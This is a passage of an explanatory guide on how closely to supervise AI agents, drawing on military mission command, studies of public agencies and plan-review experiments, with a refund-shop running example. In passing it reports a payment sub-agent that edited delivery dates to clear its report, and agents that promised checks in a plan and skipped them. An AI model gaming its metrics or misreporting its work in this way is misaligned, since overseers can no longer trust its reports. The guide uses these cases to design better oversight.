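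The British Army also teaches mission command, but critics say its orders are becoming longer and more complicated. The Royal Signals Institution's *Something Rotten* (2026) reports a lecture by Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer. For many years he has asked senior officers in Britain and allied countries whether headquarters are too large, and whether their orders are too complex and take too long, and nearly all say yes. He also compared planning manuals and found that methods once described in a few pages now fill dozens. In one exercise, a modern headquarters that followed every step needed many hours for a task that officers could once learn and complete in under an hour.

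Storr's *Ten Years Observing Command And Control* (2015) describes a year spent examining command posts in Canada, Corsica, Ramstein and Madrid, followed by more than a decade of less formal observation. But none of these writers measured the length of actual orders over time, and asking "are your orders too complex?" encourages people to say yes. Orders may also have grown for a good reason. Bickers's *Adopting Mission Command*, a review of Donald Vandergriff's book of the same name, mentions Anthony King's view that new planning tools are a response to larger and more complex operations.

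Still, a manager who believes in delegation could end up prescribing everything. She adds a rule after the £850 refund and another after the double payments, and a year later the agent's instructions fill ten pages. In *The Changing Character of Command*, Storr recommends that orders become brief after the initial ones for a campaign. The U.S. Army wants every control measure to have a specific purpose, and this advice is easier to apply. The manager could write beside each rule the error it is meant to prevent, and delete the rule if the refund tool now blocks that error.

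Almost all of this evidence comes from case histories that authors selected. The American manual illustrates initiative with paratroopers scattered across Sicily in 1943 and with Corporal Alvin York, who returned from the Argonne Forest in 1918 with 132 prisoners. It doesn't cover similar attempts that failed. Sonnenberger observes that people often seem able to judge a departure from orders only by whether it succeeded. He quotes Erwin Rommel, who attacked a mountain position in the First World War after his battalion had ordered a withdrawal, and later described the attack in his own book. The German army, which is usually cited as the model, lost both world wars, though for many reasons besides its style of command. The manager can use these cases to find possible mechanisms, such as slow messages or poor coordination between neighbouring units, but not to work out how much freedom produces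 the best results. For that she needs statistics, which researchers have gathered in civilian workplaces.

### The case against delegating as much as possible

Lythgoe (2020) supports mission command but makes the fullest argument against extreme decentralisation. *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, argues against pushing every decision down to the lowest possible level, as some officers want.

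Moltke famously remarked that no plan is certain to survive first contact with the enemy, but he also warned against abandoning a well-made plan without pressing need. At Sedan in 1940, Heinz Guderian's corps attacked with detailed written orders for a river crossing it had rehearsed before the campaign. One division then pushed on without orders, as Guderian would have wanted, while the divisions on either side made little progress. This left it in a narrow, exposed position with no tanks, and it held only because Guderian and his staff rushed armour across the river just ahead of a French counterattack. The division's initiative won ground, but it depended on planning beforehand and quick coordination afterwards.

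Lythgoe's next example is Israel, which in 1956 gave its brigades even more independence than the Germans had given theirs. The Israeli brigades failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. In the 1967 war, higher commanders coordinated the brigades and divisions much more closely, and Israel won spectacularly. The degree of control still varied. General Tal improvised his way along the Mediterranean coast, while General Sharon ran a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position.

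A clear intent is not enough, because the commander bases it on a forecast of the situation and subordinates rely on that shared picture to coordinate. As events move away from the forecast, each subordinate can act sensibly on what they see locally and still leave a neighbour exposed. Shared understanding therefore degrades unless the commander keeps renewing it.

Lythgoe is just as critical of commanders who respond by tightening control. They confuse risk, which depends on how likely an event is and how bad it would be, with uncertainty, where they lack the information to estimate either. He argues that when commanders are uncertain, they need people on the spot who can react. His solution is a cycle in which the commander sets the minimum control the situation requires, communicates the intent, lets subordinates act, and uses their reports to adjust the level of control. The minimum may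 be very strict for a difficult attack and loose for a pursuit.

Vandergriff's earlier book makes the opposing case. As Bickers summarises it, the US Army is so absorbed in process and synchronisation that it trains leaders to follow checklists, and it should adopt the German approach wholeheartedly. Lythgoe agrees that commanders control too much but disagrees about the remedy, and the history doesn't settle the dispute. Bickers thinks Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* makes a stronger case for decentralised armies than Vandergriff does, yet Lythgoe takes his account of the Israeli failure from the same book. Lythgoe's comparison of 1956 with 1967 is also weaker than it looks, because in 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning.

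Lythgoe's complaint that doctrine treats control as a fixed balance is also partly outdated. He cites a 2016 manual, but by 2019 the U.S. Army was telling commanders to continuously reassess and adjust the level of control.

A disagreement about trust matters more for agents. The U.S. Army has leaders give more direction until they are satisfied that subordinates understand the task. Lythgoe replies that extra controls can't make up for missing trust, because a force that can't delegate can't adapt quickly enough to win. His argument assumes a fast-moving enemy. The manager can leave refunds in a queue overnight, so extra control takes up her attention and causes some delay, but the delay isn't decisive as it could be in battle. She is better off following the Army's approach and starting with strict controls.

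His point that understanding wears out applies almost unchanged to agents. The refund agent that worked for two months and slowly became more generous was still operating under an intent the manager wrote at the start. To renew that intent, she has to compare it with recent refunds and decide whether it still describes what she wants, which automatic reminders can't do for her.

### How far an agent resembles an officer

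Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, applies mission command to AI agents. He is a US Air Force cyber officer who, as a hobby, runs dozens of agents at home that look for underpriced computer hardware. He wants the military to treat agents as subordinates, each with a mission, a clear intent and a human commander. His hobby is thin evidence for a policy on war, as he more or less admits, because nobody else audits it, but he is frank about where the comparison between agents and subordinates fails.

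Officers can keep their orders short because they went to the same schools and use words the same way. Sub-agents running on one model also have a lot in common, but none of them has ever worked in the shop, so they may cooperate smoothly while using the wrong delivery date. The manager therefore has to spell out more than she would for an experienced colleague, especially the exceptions that "everyone knows".

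An officer's competence is also easier to predict than an AI agent's. People who can do a difficult job can usually do an easy one of the same kind. Nichols cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success with ordinary refunds therefore doesn't qualify an agent to handle split orders or foreign currencies. It should be given more freedom on each type of task only after it has done that type well.

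The military comparison is weakest on responsibility. A captain who receives authority has to answer for how he uses it, which gives him a reason to check his decisions. Nichols argues that tasks can pass down a chain of agents but accountability stays entirely with the human commander, because an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. If the manager withholds the authority to make large payments, she should give it to a named person, since she would still be responsible for anything an "approval agent" approved.

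Officers can also refuse orders. Sonnenberger notes that German soldiers must disobey an order that would make them commit a crime. A good officer will object to an order that is merely foolish. AI models turn down some requests, but a refund to the wrong customer looks as harmless as a refund to the right one. Agents often carry on despite contrary evidence, so the manager can't treat a lack of objections as a sign that her instructions make sense.

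One of the oldest arguments for mission command is that it develops people. Stahel quotes a Prussian order of 1858 which warned that superiors who intervene too early prevent their subordinates from learning independence. A commander may therefore let a subordinate make a mistake so that he becomes a better officer. But an AI agent usually learns nothing lasting from a job unless someone changes its instructions, its stored notes or the model itself, so a manager who sees an avoidable mistake coming has little reason to let it happen.

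The argument from limited attention still applies despite all these differences. Moltke warned that commanders who keep intervening take over others' work until they have more than they can manage. Faster messages removed much of the need for independence in Sigg's divisions, but they don't give the manager more time to read 200 refunds.

She also has advantages that no commander has had. Officers earn trust over years of shared experience, whereas she can give the agent last month's orders with the payment tool switched off and compare its decisions with what customers were owed. She can then change one sentence of the instructions and rerun the month. The surrounding software can record every hand-off word for word. Nichols proposes small trial units of ten people, each with its own agents, which would keep a record of every model version, order, task and human intervention. He would start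 them on intelligence and cyber work and keep them away from lethal force.

Because models are copied, such tests are more valuable and mistakes are more dangerous. A flaw in a model can appear in every agent that runs on it, whereas one soldier's bad day, as Nichols puts it, doesn't affect a thousand others. If a trial exposes the flaw, one repair can reach all the copies. The results hold only for the version she tested, so when the provider replaces the model, she should repeat the trial before giving the new one the same freedom.

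## Decide how closely to supervise, from projects and public agencies

Some government ministries let their officials decide much for themselves, while others that do the same kind of work monitor them closely. Economists and political scientists have used such differences to measure the effect of close supervision on results. Results are mostly better under looser control, but some of the reasons don't apply to a refund agent.

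### Who really makes the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to approve or overrule a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. Real authority usually belongs to whoever has the information. The shop's manager has formal authority over all 200 refunds if each one needs her approval. But if she can't tell which parcels were late, she can only rubber-stamp the agent's recommendations, approving them without examining them, so the agent has the real authority.

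She could investigate each case herself, but in Aghion and Tirole's model that has a side effect. Let *E* be the probability that a supervisor finds the best option on her own, and *e* the probability that her subordinate finds a good one. If she finds it, the result is worth 1 to her. If only the subordinate has found something, she accepts his proposal, which is worth α to her. The closer their aims, the closer α is to 1. If neither finds anything, she gets nothing. Her average result is

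*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α

The subordinate's search matters only when the supervisor has no answer of her own, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. He therefore has less reason to try when she is more likely to find the answer herself. In a simple version of the model, his chance of finding an answer, *e*, equals 1 − *E*. If their aims nearly agree, with α at 0.9, a supervisor who never investigates gets 0.9. One who finds the answer half the time gets only 0.725, because her subordinate now finds something only half as often. With α at 0.5, the same change raises her result from 0.5 to 0.625. These figures don't account for the time she spends investigating.

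A supervisor who can overrule everything but knows less than her staff therefore either approves blindly or learns just enough to discourage them. Discouraging them harms her most when their goals are close to hers. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, found a possible example at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), where headquarters controls field staff tightly. One interviewee said that very few of her colleagues learned much about the world beyond the embassy walls, because they had no way to use what they learned.

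### Work that is hard to specify or measure

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) examines 4,700 public projects in Nigeria. Most were construction projects, such as boreholes, dams, roads and buildings, and independent teams had inspected how much of each was complete. The researchers surveyed the 63 government organisations responsible and scored each one on the autonomy it gave officials and on its use of monitoring and performance incentives. Different organisations often built the same kind of thing, such as the small dams built by the ministries of water, agriculture and environment, so the researchers could compare similar projects under different management.

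In the 2013 working paper, Rasul and Rogger linked one standard deviation more autonomy, roughly the step from an average organisation to one in the top sixth, to a 14% higher completion rate. The same increase in monitoring and incentives was associated with a 12% lower rate. In a revised version, these differences are 18% and 14% respectively.

Nobody assigned autonomy at random, so well-run organisations may both grant more of it and finish more projects. Rasul and Rogger found no sign that past completion rates determined how an organisation managed its staff, and officials had no say in their first posting. That rules out some other explanations, but not all. Besides the right to decide, the autonomy score covers teamwork, flexible working and how widely an organisation spreads its work.

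Monitoring and incentives did the most harm on complex projects. Rasul and Rogger think this is because officials on such projects have many tasks, and rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Other results fit the theory less well. Autonomy helped about as much on simple projects as on complex ones, and it helped less where more staff had degrees. It helped more where officials reported seeing more corruption, perhaps because senior managers could steer work away from the worst offenders.

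*Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* (Rasul et al., 2020), a follow-up in Ghana, found the same overall pattern in more than 3,600 tasks across 45 civil service organisations. Monitoring and incentives did less harm when a task was clear in advance, and autonomy did more good when people could tell afterwards whether the task was complete. This study is observational too, but its findings are easier to apply because the manager can check each part of the refund job for both kinds of clarity. She can define in advance who gets 10% back, so strict rules should do little harm there. An apology to someone whose wedding dress arrived after the wedding is hard to specify beforehand but easy to judge once written, so the agent can draft it freely and she can read it before it goes out.

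### Aid projects in unpredictable places

Honig examined over 9,000 aid projects that nine agencies ran in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. The agencies or outside evaluators had rated each project's success, and he converted their ratings to a six-point scale. He measured each agency's autonomy with surveys of how it delivered aid, including how predictable its funding was and whether it used the recipient country's purchasing system. He then asked whether the agencies' results suffered equally in unstable countries.

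All the agencies did worse in more fragile countries, but the ratings of those with little autonomy fell much further. The model predicts that the least autonomous agency's rating would be more than half a point lower in a country as fragile as Nigeria in 2014 than in one like Armenia, while the most autonomous agency's would be about 0.06 points lower. Honig argues that this is because targets set at headquarters go out of date when conditions change quickly, and staff on the spot need room to respond.

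The study compares each agency with itself in different countries, so it can't show which agency was best overall. It also covers only nine agencies, and its measure of autonomy is indirect, although that measure agreed fairly well with a small survey of aid experts. Self-assessment could also have biased the result, but it held when Honig accounted for who had done the evaluation. The Center for Global Development's *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish* describes his wider analysis of over 14,000 projects and also reports that autonomy helps more in fragile states and in certain kinds of project.

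Two projects in South Africa show how measurement can distort the work. USAID and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) both wanted to improve how municipalities managed their money and services. USAID sent trainers for sessions of up to a day and counted who attended, which one person involved called counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. Honig judges the DFID project substantially more successful, though not a triumph. A resident adviser might well achieve more than a one-day trainer under any reporting system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of control. It does show that accurate numbers can hide a failing project, since the training sessions took place and people attended them.

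### When the supervisor is the bottleneck

The best causal evidence comes from *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021), which reports a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. These officers buy supplies for public offices, and a government monitor normally has to approve a purchase before the money is released. Some officers received more authority over their purchases, some performance pay, some both, and the rest neither.

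Giving officers more authority but no performance pay cut prices by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger under monitors who tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect except where the monitor approved purchases promptly, presumably because officers can't earn a bonus for a good price if approval comes too late for them to get that price.

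An officer may overpay out of carelessness or for a bribe, but a monitor has their own aims too and may cause delays that cost more than the waste they prevent. Whether to shift authority depends on whose aims are further from the public's. The experiment was too short to show who would apply for the officers' jobs if the change became permanent. VoxDev's *Autonomy* says more freedom could attract dishonest officers, and suggests combining that freedom with rigorous audits after the purchase. The goods in the experiment were also standard items whose prices the researchers could compare, so they are much easier to audit than, say, consultancy.

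The manager can measure her delay by recording when each refund reaches her queue and when she deals with it. If refunds wait a week for her and she changes none of them, she is acting like the slow monitor in Punjab.

### Which findings carry over to an AI agent

The split between formal and real authority applies to AI agents almost unchanged. An approval button gives the manager the right to decide, but she can use it only as well as her information allows. However, an agent's information is easier to share than a field worker's. An aid worker may sense that a minister is about to lose his job without being able to prove it. The refund agent works from records that the surrounding software can show the manager, so she mostly lacks the time to read them.

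Discouragement is the part of the model that applies least to AI agents. The refund agent doesn't search the database less thoroughly because the supervisor might overrule it, so *e* in the formula stays the same whatever she does. If *e* and α are both 0.9, her result is *E* + (1 − *E*) × 0.81, which rises steadily with *E*. Some supervision that would backfire with civil servants could therefore be worthwhile with an AI agent. But the model assumes that a supervisor who thinks she knows the answer is right, and the people who edited the correct alarm plan in the experiment by He and colleagues were wrong.

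Targets can distort an agent's work much as they did the training project. The payment sub-agent that edited delivery dates to clear its report was likewise producing the number someone had asked for. Training a model on people's approval could create a similar problem, because the model may learn to do what gets approved instead of what is right.

Honig's finding about unpredictable places depends on field staff knowing more than headquarters about what has changed, which may not be true of an agent and its manager. When a storm closes the roads, the refund agent may see only that more parcels are late, while the manager has read the news, so the agent has reason to consult her. If the bank returns a new error code, the agent may have the better information and should have room to try another way.

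Expecting an audit also gives a procurement officer a reason to behave well today, but a review next month probably gives the refund agent no such reason, so the audit helps only if someone acts on what it finds. The Nigerian results also come from a place where 38% of projects never started. Giving officials more freedom may have helped projects start there, but an agent starts within seconds, and the shop's main risk is that it will finish the wrong job.

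### Stage gates

Companies that develop new products often divide a project into phases and release money for one phase at a time, which is closer supervision than an audit at the end but looser than approving every step. Robert Cooper, a management researcher, popularised the method in *Stage-Gate Systems* (1990). At each gate, the review between phases, the team presents agreed results, such as a working prototype, and senior managers compare them with criteria set in advance. The managers can fund the next phase, stop the project, put it on hold or send the team back to redo something. Later phases usually cost more, so the company learns what it can cheaply before it commits to building a factory.

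A gate protects the company only if it stops some projects. Cooper later complained that at many firms, a project that had started was almost certain to continue despite the gates. A gate can fail because people relax its criteria, or because they find it too painful to stop a project that doesn't meet them.

NASA's reviews before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 show how criteria can become less strict in practice. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA's booster managers had placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985, after hot gas damaged the rubber seals in a booster, and had then waived it for six consecutive flights. The senior officials who reviewed Challenger's readiness did not know about the constraint or the waivers. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying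 below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Thiokol's management reversed that advice after NASA managers challenged it, and all seven crew members died in the accident the next day.

Each waiver looked reasonable because the earlier flights had all returned safely. The refund agent's goodwill payments grew in the same way, as each exception became a precedent for the next. A waiver should therefore expire after one use, and whoever decides at the next gate should see it displayed.

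Experiments support the reluctance to stop. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students each played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. When the part that had received the first round of money did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students who were told that someone else had chosen it gave it about $9 million.

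Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), asked people whether a company should spend a last million dollars on a radar-evading plane after a rival had launched a better one. 85% said yes when the company had already spent nine million on the project, compared with 17% when it had spent nothing. The money in both studies was imaginary, and real executives face consequences that might make them more careful or more stubborn.

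An AI agent's work is often quick to redo. If the manager throws away 200 calculated refunds, the shop loses a few minutes of computing, so she has little reason to defend them. But she may have approved the plan herself and told customers to expect their money by Friday. Staw's result suggests asking someone else, such as the finance clerk, to decide whether the payments should go ahead.

### Do late corrections cost a hundred times more?

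People often justify early reviews by claiming that an error becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a project. The usual source is Barry Boehm, a software engineer who reported the pattern in 1976 and charted it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). He used data from large systems at IBM, the telephone company GTE, Bell Labs and the defence contractor TRW. The cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before delivery on the larger projects, but much less on small ones.

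*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the later citations and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's book or related work. It identified only nine sources with data from real projects, and in most cases nobody could still check the original figures. A 2004 NASA report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used project data, and four were fictitious examples. The sources with real data also disagreed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery cost more than a hundred times as much as early ones on large projects, while a NASA centre found that some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours late.

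Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each defect entered the work, when they removed it and how long they spent. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, so the figures include the time taken to find a defect and check the repair. The table gives the median minutes per defect.

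| Where the error began | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The only statistically significant increase is threefold, for planning errors that remained until unit testing, when programmers test each part separately. No increase in the table is close to a hundredfold, and neither is the increase for the slowest tenth of fixes.

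A moderate effect could still exist. Fix times varied so much that even the rise from 13 to 33 minutes for requirements errors wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers had too few projects of any one kind to look for the effect within each kind. The median project lasted only 61 days and had a team of six, closer to Boehm's small projects than to his large ones. All the teams used the Team Software Process, whose many personal and peer reviews may catch the worst errors before they spread. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the process. The data also stop before delivery, so they provide no evidence for or against the claims about software already in use.

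### What this does to the case for checking plans first

The hundredfold figure is no longer a good reason to put the manager's only check on the plan. If she finds the wrong delivery date after the agent has drawn up its list, the agent can repeat the search and the calculation in minutes. Even if this took three times as long as correcting the plan, the delay would hardly matter. Agents can redo this kind of work faster than any of the programmers in the study could, as long as someone also removes the wrong definition from the agent's notes.

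The cost of the mistake jumps once the shop pays out the £510 in undeserved refunds, because it can't easily get the money back. Menzies and colleagues measured the labour of repairing software, not the harm software does to its users, so their result isn't evidence against a check before a step like this.

An early check is still valuable when the work before the next check is expensive or slow. If an agent books a laboratory for three weeks based on a wrong assumption, those weeks are lost. An early check also helps when the error will be harder to see later, such as when a plan uses the wrong date and the resulting spreadsheet shows only names and amounts. But if the spreadsheet shows the date used for each order, the reviewer can learn more from it than from the plan.

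How closely the manager should supervise therefore depends largely on when the agent pays. If the refunds wait in a queue, she can check the plan and the list together just before she releases the money, and a mistake wastes only a few minutes of the agent's work. If the agent pays each customer as soon as it calculates the amount, she can check only the plan before the first payment goes out.

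## Review the plan before work begins

The manager's four-line plan gives her almost nothing to check, which matters most when the refund agent pays each customer as it goes. Programmers face the same problem. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now have a "plan mode", in which the agent studies the existing program and proposes changes before making any. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) builds a more structured version and compares it with ordinary plan mode.

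### From investigation to approval

The procedure has four steps, mostly taken from Waypoint.

1. The agent investigates without changing anything. It can read the policy, search the orders and ask the manager questions, but the plan is the only file it may write. Waypoint sets this limit through instructions to the agent. The shop should also withhold the payment and email tools until the manager approves, because an agent can ignore an instruction.

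2. The agent writes the plan and rereads it twice. On the first pass it looks for premises it used without stating them. On the second it moves details that only it needs, such as database queries, into sections the reader can open.

3. The manager questions the plan. She can comment on a line, reject an assumption, change the text or add a test. The agent returns a new version with the changes marked, and she checks that it dealt with her point.

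4. Approval releases a bounded piece of work. Software stores the exact version she approved, with the number of refunds, the total amount and an expiry date. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend tying each approval to a specific target and change, and checking its conditions again just before execution. If the manager approved 140 refunds and the agent arrives at the payment step with 200, the software should stop it.

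Waypoint treats an assumption as accepted unless the reviewer rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this because people might click through a long row of compulsory confirmations. But a reviewer who doesn't reject an assumption may not have read it, so the shop should require an explicit answer for the one or two assumptions that determine who gets paid.

Questions are probably safer than edits, because people sometimes break a good plan when they rewrite it. A question can lead to an explanation without changing the plan, as 14 of the 137 requests did in the Waypoint experiment. Participants also seemed to prefer questions to edits. They left 56 comments in Waypoint and edited the text directly only twice.

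Small tasks don't need a plan review, because reading the plan would take longer than the task. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), developers working on production software usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks. One developer put these at a few dozen seconds to a minute.

### What the plan has to show

A plan that someone can review needs seven parts:

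- Scope: the result the agent will produce, preferably with a number attached.
- Exclusions: related work that the agent will leave alone.
- Assumptions, each with its evidence. Waypoint distinguishes something the agent saw for itself, a claim from a named outside source, a premise that a later test will check, and a bare assertion. If the agent has neither seen the evidence nor planned a test, it must state what happens if the assumption is false.
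- Choices, with the reasons for them and the alternatives the agent rejected. The agent should flag any choice that departs from the request or from normal practice.
- Tests of success with a yes-or-no answer. For each one, the plan names the check that software will run and the expected result, or marks the test as needing a person.
- Irreversible actions, with their number and largest size. Waypoint has no separate heading for these, perhaps because developers can usually discard code before release. An agent that handles money needs one.
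- What the agent could not inspect, and why.

The last part is easy to fill in badly. Du and colleagues, who work on agents for an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, want agents to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed or that they had no permission to run. An empty error log proves little if the software that collects errors has stopped. Likewise, "no earlier compensation found" is reassuring only if the refund agent looked where the service desk records compensation.

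### A refund plan with a hidden error

Suppose the agent's ordinary plan is to find orders that arrived more than two days after the promised date, calculate 10% of each order price, pay the refunds, and email the customers. Every line agrees with the policy. The agent intends to count from the checkout estimate, but the manager takes "promised date" to mean the firm date set at shipping and approves the plan.

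The structured version describes the same intentions.

| Part | The refund agent's plan |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refund 10% of the price of 200 November orders, £1,700 in total, and email each customer. |
| Exclusions | Lost parcels, returns, and orders from other months. |
| Assumption 1 | "Promised date" means the estimate shown at checkout. Evidence: none; the policy does not name a database field. If false, some customers will get money for parcels that came on time. |
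| Assumption 2 | Nobody has compensated these customers already. Evidence: the payment system shows no earlier refunds. |
| Choice | Use the checkout estimate, because every order has one. Rejected: the firm date, which would give 140 refunds and £1,190. |
| Tests | Each refund equals 10% of its order price. No email goes out before the bank accepts the payment. |
| Irreversible | 200 payments and 200 emails. |
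| Not inspected | The service desk's records; access denied. |

The manager can now reject the first assumption without knowing anything about databases, because she wrote the policy. Even if she only skims the numbers, the gap between 200 and 140 refunds gives her a reason to stop. The last row may also remind her that the service desk has paid some customers by hand, which the payment system wouldn't show.

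The plan can't show the later refund entered in pence, but ordinary software would stop that £850 payment if it ran the first test before releasing the money.

All this depends on the agent recognising that it has made an assumption, and an agent that never noticed the second date would have nothing to report. The manager can reduce this risk by asking the agent to name the database field behind each policy term that determines who gets paid. The agent then has to write down "checkout estimate" even if it sees no ambiguity. Asking the agent to decide a sample order in advance, like a military back-brief, would expose the same mistake.

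### How developers read plans

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who write software with agents, nine of them professionals at large companies. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them, or passed straight through the review. One wouldn't read more than a page. Another spent under five minutes on a plan and saved the close reading for the finished code. A third had confirmed so many agent requests that it had become a habit: "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

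Five users had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. That is reasonable when the agent produces draft code, though one of them later lost half an hour during deployment because of a section of the plan they had skipped. It would be a bad habit when the agent issues refunds immediately.

Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood the request but paid less attention to whether its plan would work. One plan relied on a component that a network restriction ruled out. The restriction was in another team's wiki, where the agent hadn't looked. Other constraints existed only "in someone's head", so the agent couldn't have found them by searching.

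Felder and colleagues recruited these ten people through their own professional contacts, so we can't use six out of ten to estimate how common skimming is. The interviews are more useful for explaining why people skim.

### Sixteen developers and two kinds of plan

For the experiment, 16 developers each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature was a recycle bin for deleted bookmarks and the other let users arrange bookmarks by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and an ordinary plan mode for the other. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. The developers stopped once they had approved a plan, and agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help.

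Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary mode. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since 14 of the 16 developers took longer with Waypoint. Developers sent plans back 21 times in each condition, so Waypoint did not add rounds of revision. However, the averages include the time the agent spent rewriting, and they don't measure how carefully anyone read the plans.

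Felder and colleagues then split everything the developers wrote to the agent into single requests and sorted them by subject.

| Subject of the request | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| What the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| How to build it | 7 | 6 |
| Clarification or more detail | 14 | 25 |
| Layout or wording of the plan | 12 | 7 |
| How the agent should work | 8 | 2 |
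| Explicit approval of a part | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

The format clearly changed what people discussed. In the ordinary mode, more of their requests were about making the plan readable. Part of the increase in requests about tests was almost inevitable, though, because every phase of a Waypoint plan ends with a list of tests, which prompts comments.

The requests in the first three rows are the most likely to change the product. Reviewers made 41 of them with Waypoint and 20 without, but they also spent slightly more than twice as long with Waypoint, so they weren't more productive per minute. Waypoint may have kept them working on the substance for longer, which is still useful when people tend to skim. But seven of the 32 sessions contained no requests, and because nobody had planted errors in the plans, the experiment can't show how often reviewers catch errors in either format.

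### From approved requests to finished code

The researchers followed 51 requests that had entered an approved plan and that an agent could carry out. Agents carried out 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode.

Six of the seven failures in the ordinary mode concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. One developer asked the agent to include the full list of requirements in the plan and check the finished work against each one. The agent put this in the plan but never did the check. Excluding those six failures, one request failed in the ordinary mode and two failed with Waypoint.

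So Waypoint's advantage comes almost entirely from getting agents to do the checks they had agreed to. Its plan format may be the reason, but Waypoint also gives the agent separate instructions to run each test and record the evidence, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two. The 51 requests also came from only 13 people, often several from one session, so they are not 51 independent trials. The manager can still use the same combination by putting a test in the plan, instructing the agent to run it, and providing a place for the result.

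### More willing to approve, with no better quiz scores

After each session, the developers answered three questions from memory about the codebase and their plan. Scores did not differ significantly between the two formats, but 15 of the 16 developers felt that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Their average willingness to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes rose from 3.38 to 3.88 on a five-point scale.

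Felder and colleagues argue that people can judge a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence without understanding the whole codebase. That may be right, and a three-question quiz with 16 people could easily miss a moderate improvement. Developers rated themselves better able to judge the plan's assumptions with Waypoint, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better-organised screen raised confidence without helping people catch more errors. Making people more willing to approve plans would be a benefit if the plans were good and a hazard if they weren't. The Waypoint experiment couldn't distinguish these cases because it had no set of bad plans.

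All 32 implementations passed every test the researchers had written for the required features, as did another 16 that agents produced from the feature descriptions without any plan. On these two tasks, neither planning nor the choice of format measurably affected basic success.

The tests were too narrow to show that planning is useless. They covered the database and the server's main functions but not the screens that users see. One agent working from an ordinary plan stopped after the server work, without making the planned web and mobile changes, and still passed every test.

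Some differences appeared beyond the test results. Agents working from Waypoint plans added an average of 7.6 test cases of their own, compared with 3.3 with ordinary plans. Their code passed an automatic check for mismatched data types in 15 of 16 cases, compared with 13 of 16. They also took longer (21.7 minutes against 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 against $3.29).

Most of the developers had five years' experience or less, and all were working in an unfamiliar program. The manager knows her refund policy far better than the developers knew Karakeep, so stated assumptions should help her more. If she spends about ten extra minutes, she can expect more questions about substance and a better list for checking the result. We don't yet know how many more errors she would catch.

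### Atlassian's engineers approve most plans

Approval rates from everyday work are harder to interpret. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) describes HULA, a coding system that the software company Atlassian introduced internally in 2024. An engineer picks a task, and HULA proposes which files to change and how. The engineer can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA writes code only after the engineer approves the plan.

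| Stage | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 |
| Engineer approved it | 433 |
| HULA produced code | 376 |
| Engineer submitted the code for colleagues to review | 95 |
| Code entered the product | 56 |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans they received, but only about one in eight of those plans led to code in the product. In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description.

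The 82% approval rate doesn't establish how carefully engineers reviewed the plans. Approving a plan was the only way to see HULA's code and committed them to nothing, so a sensible engineer might approve a doubtful plan just to see the result. Engineers may also have abandoned some of the 94 unapproved plans rather than rejected them, because the researchers counted anyone who didn't continue as having dropped out. The later losses don't prove that the plans were wrong either, since HULA ran on GPT-4, which often wrote faulty code even from a sound plan.

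HULA's results also show how much a plan depends on what people write down. It found an average of 86% of the files that needed changing on a public set of programming tasks, but only 30% on Atlassian's own tasks. Atlassian's task descriptions were about a quarter as long, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggest that its teams share much of the detail in meetings and chats. Its tasks also involved more programming languages and larger changes, so short descriptions explain only part of the gap. A refund agent given only the written policy would have the same trouble with the service desk's informal habits.

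### Plan approval at a particle accelerator

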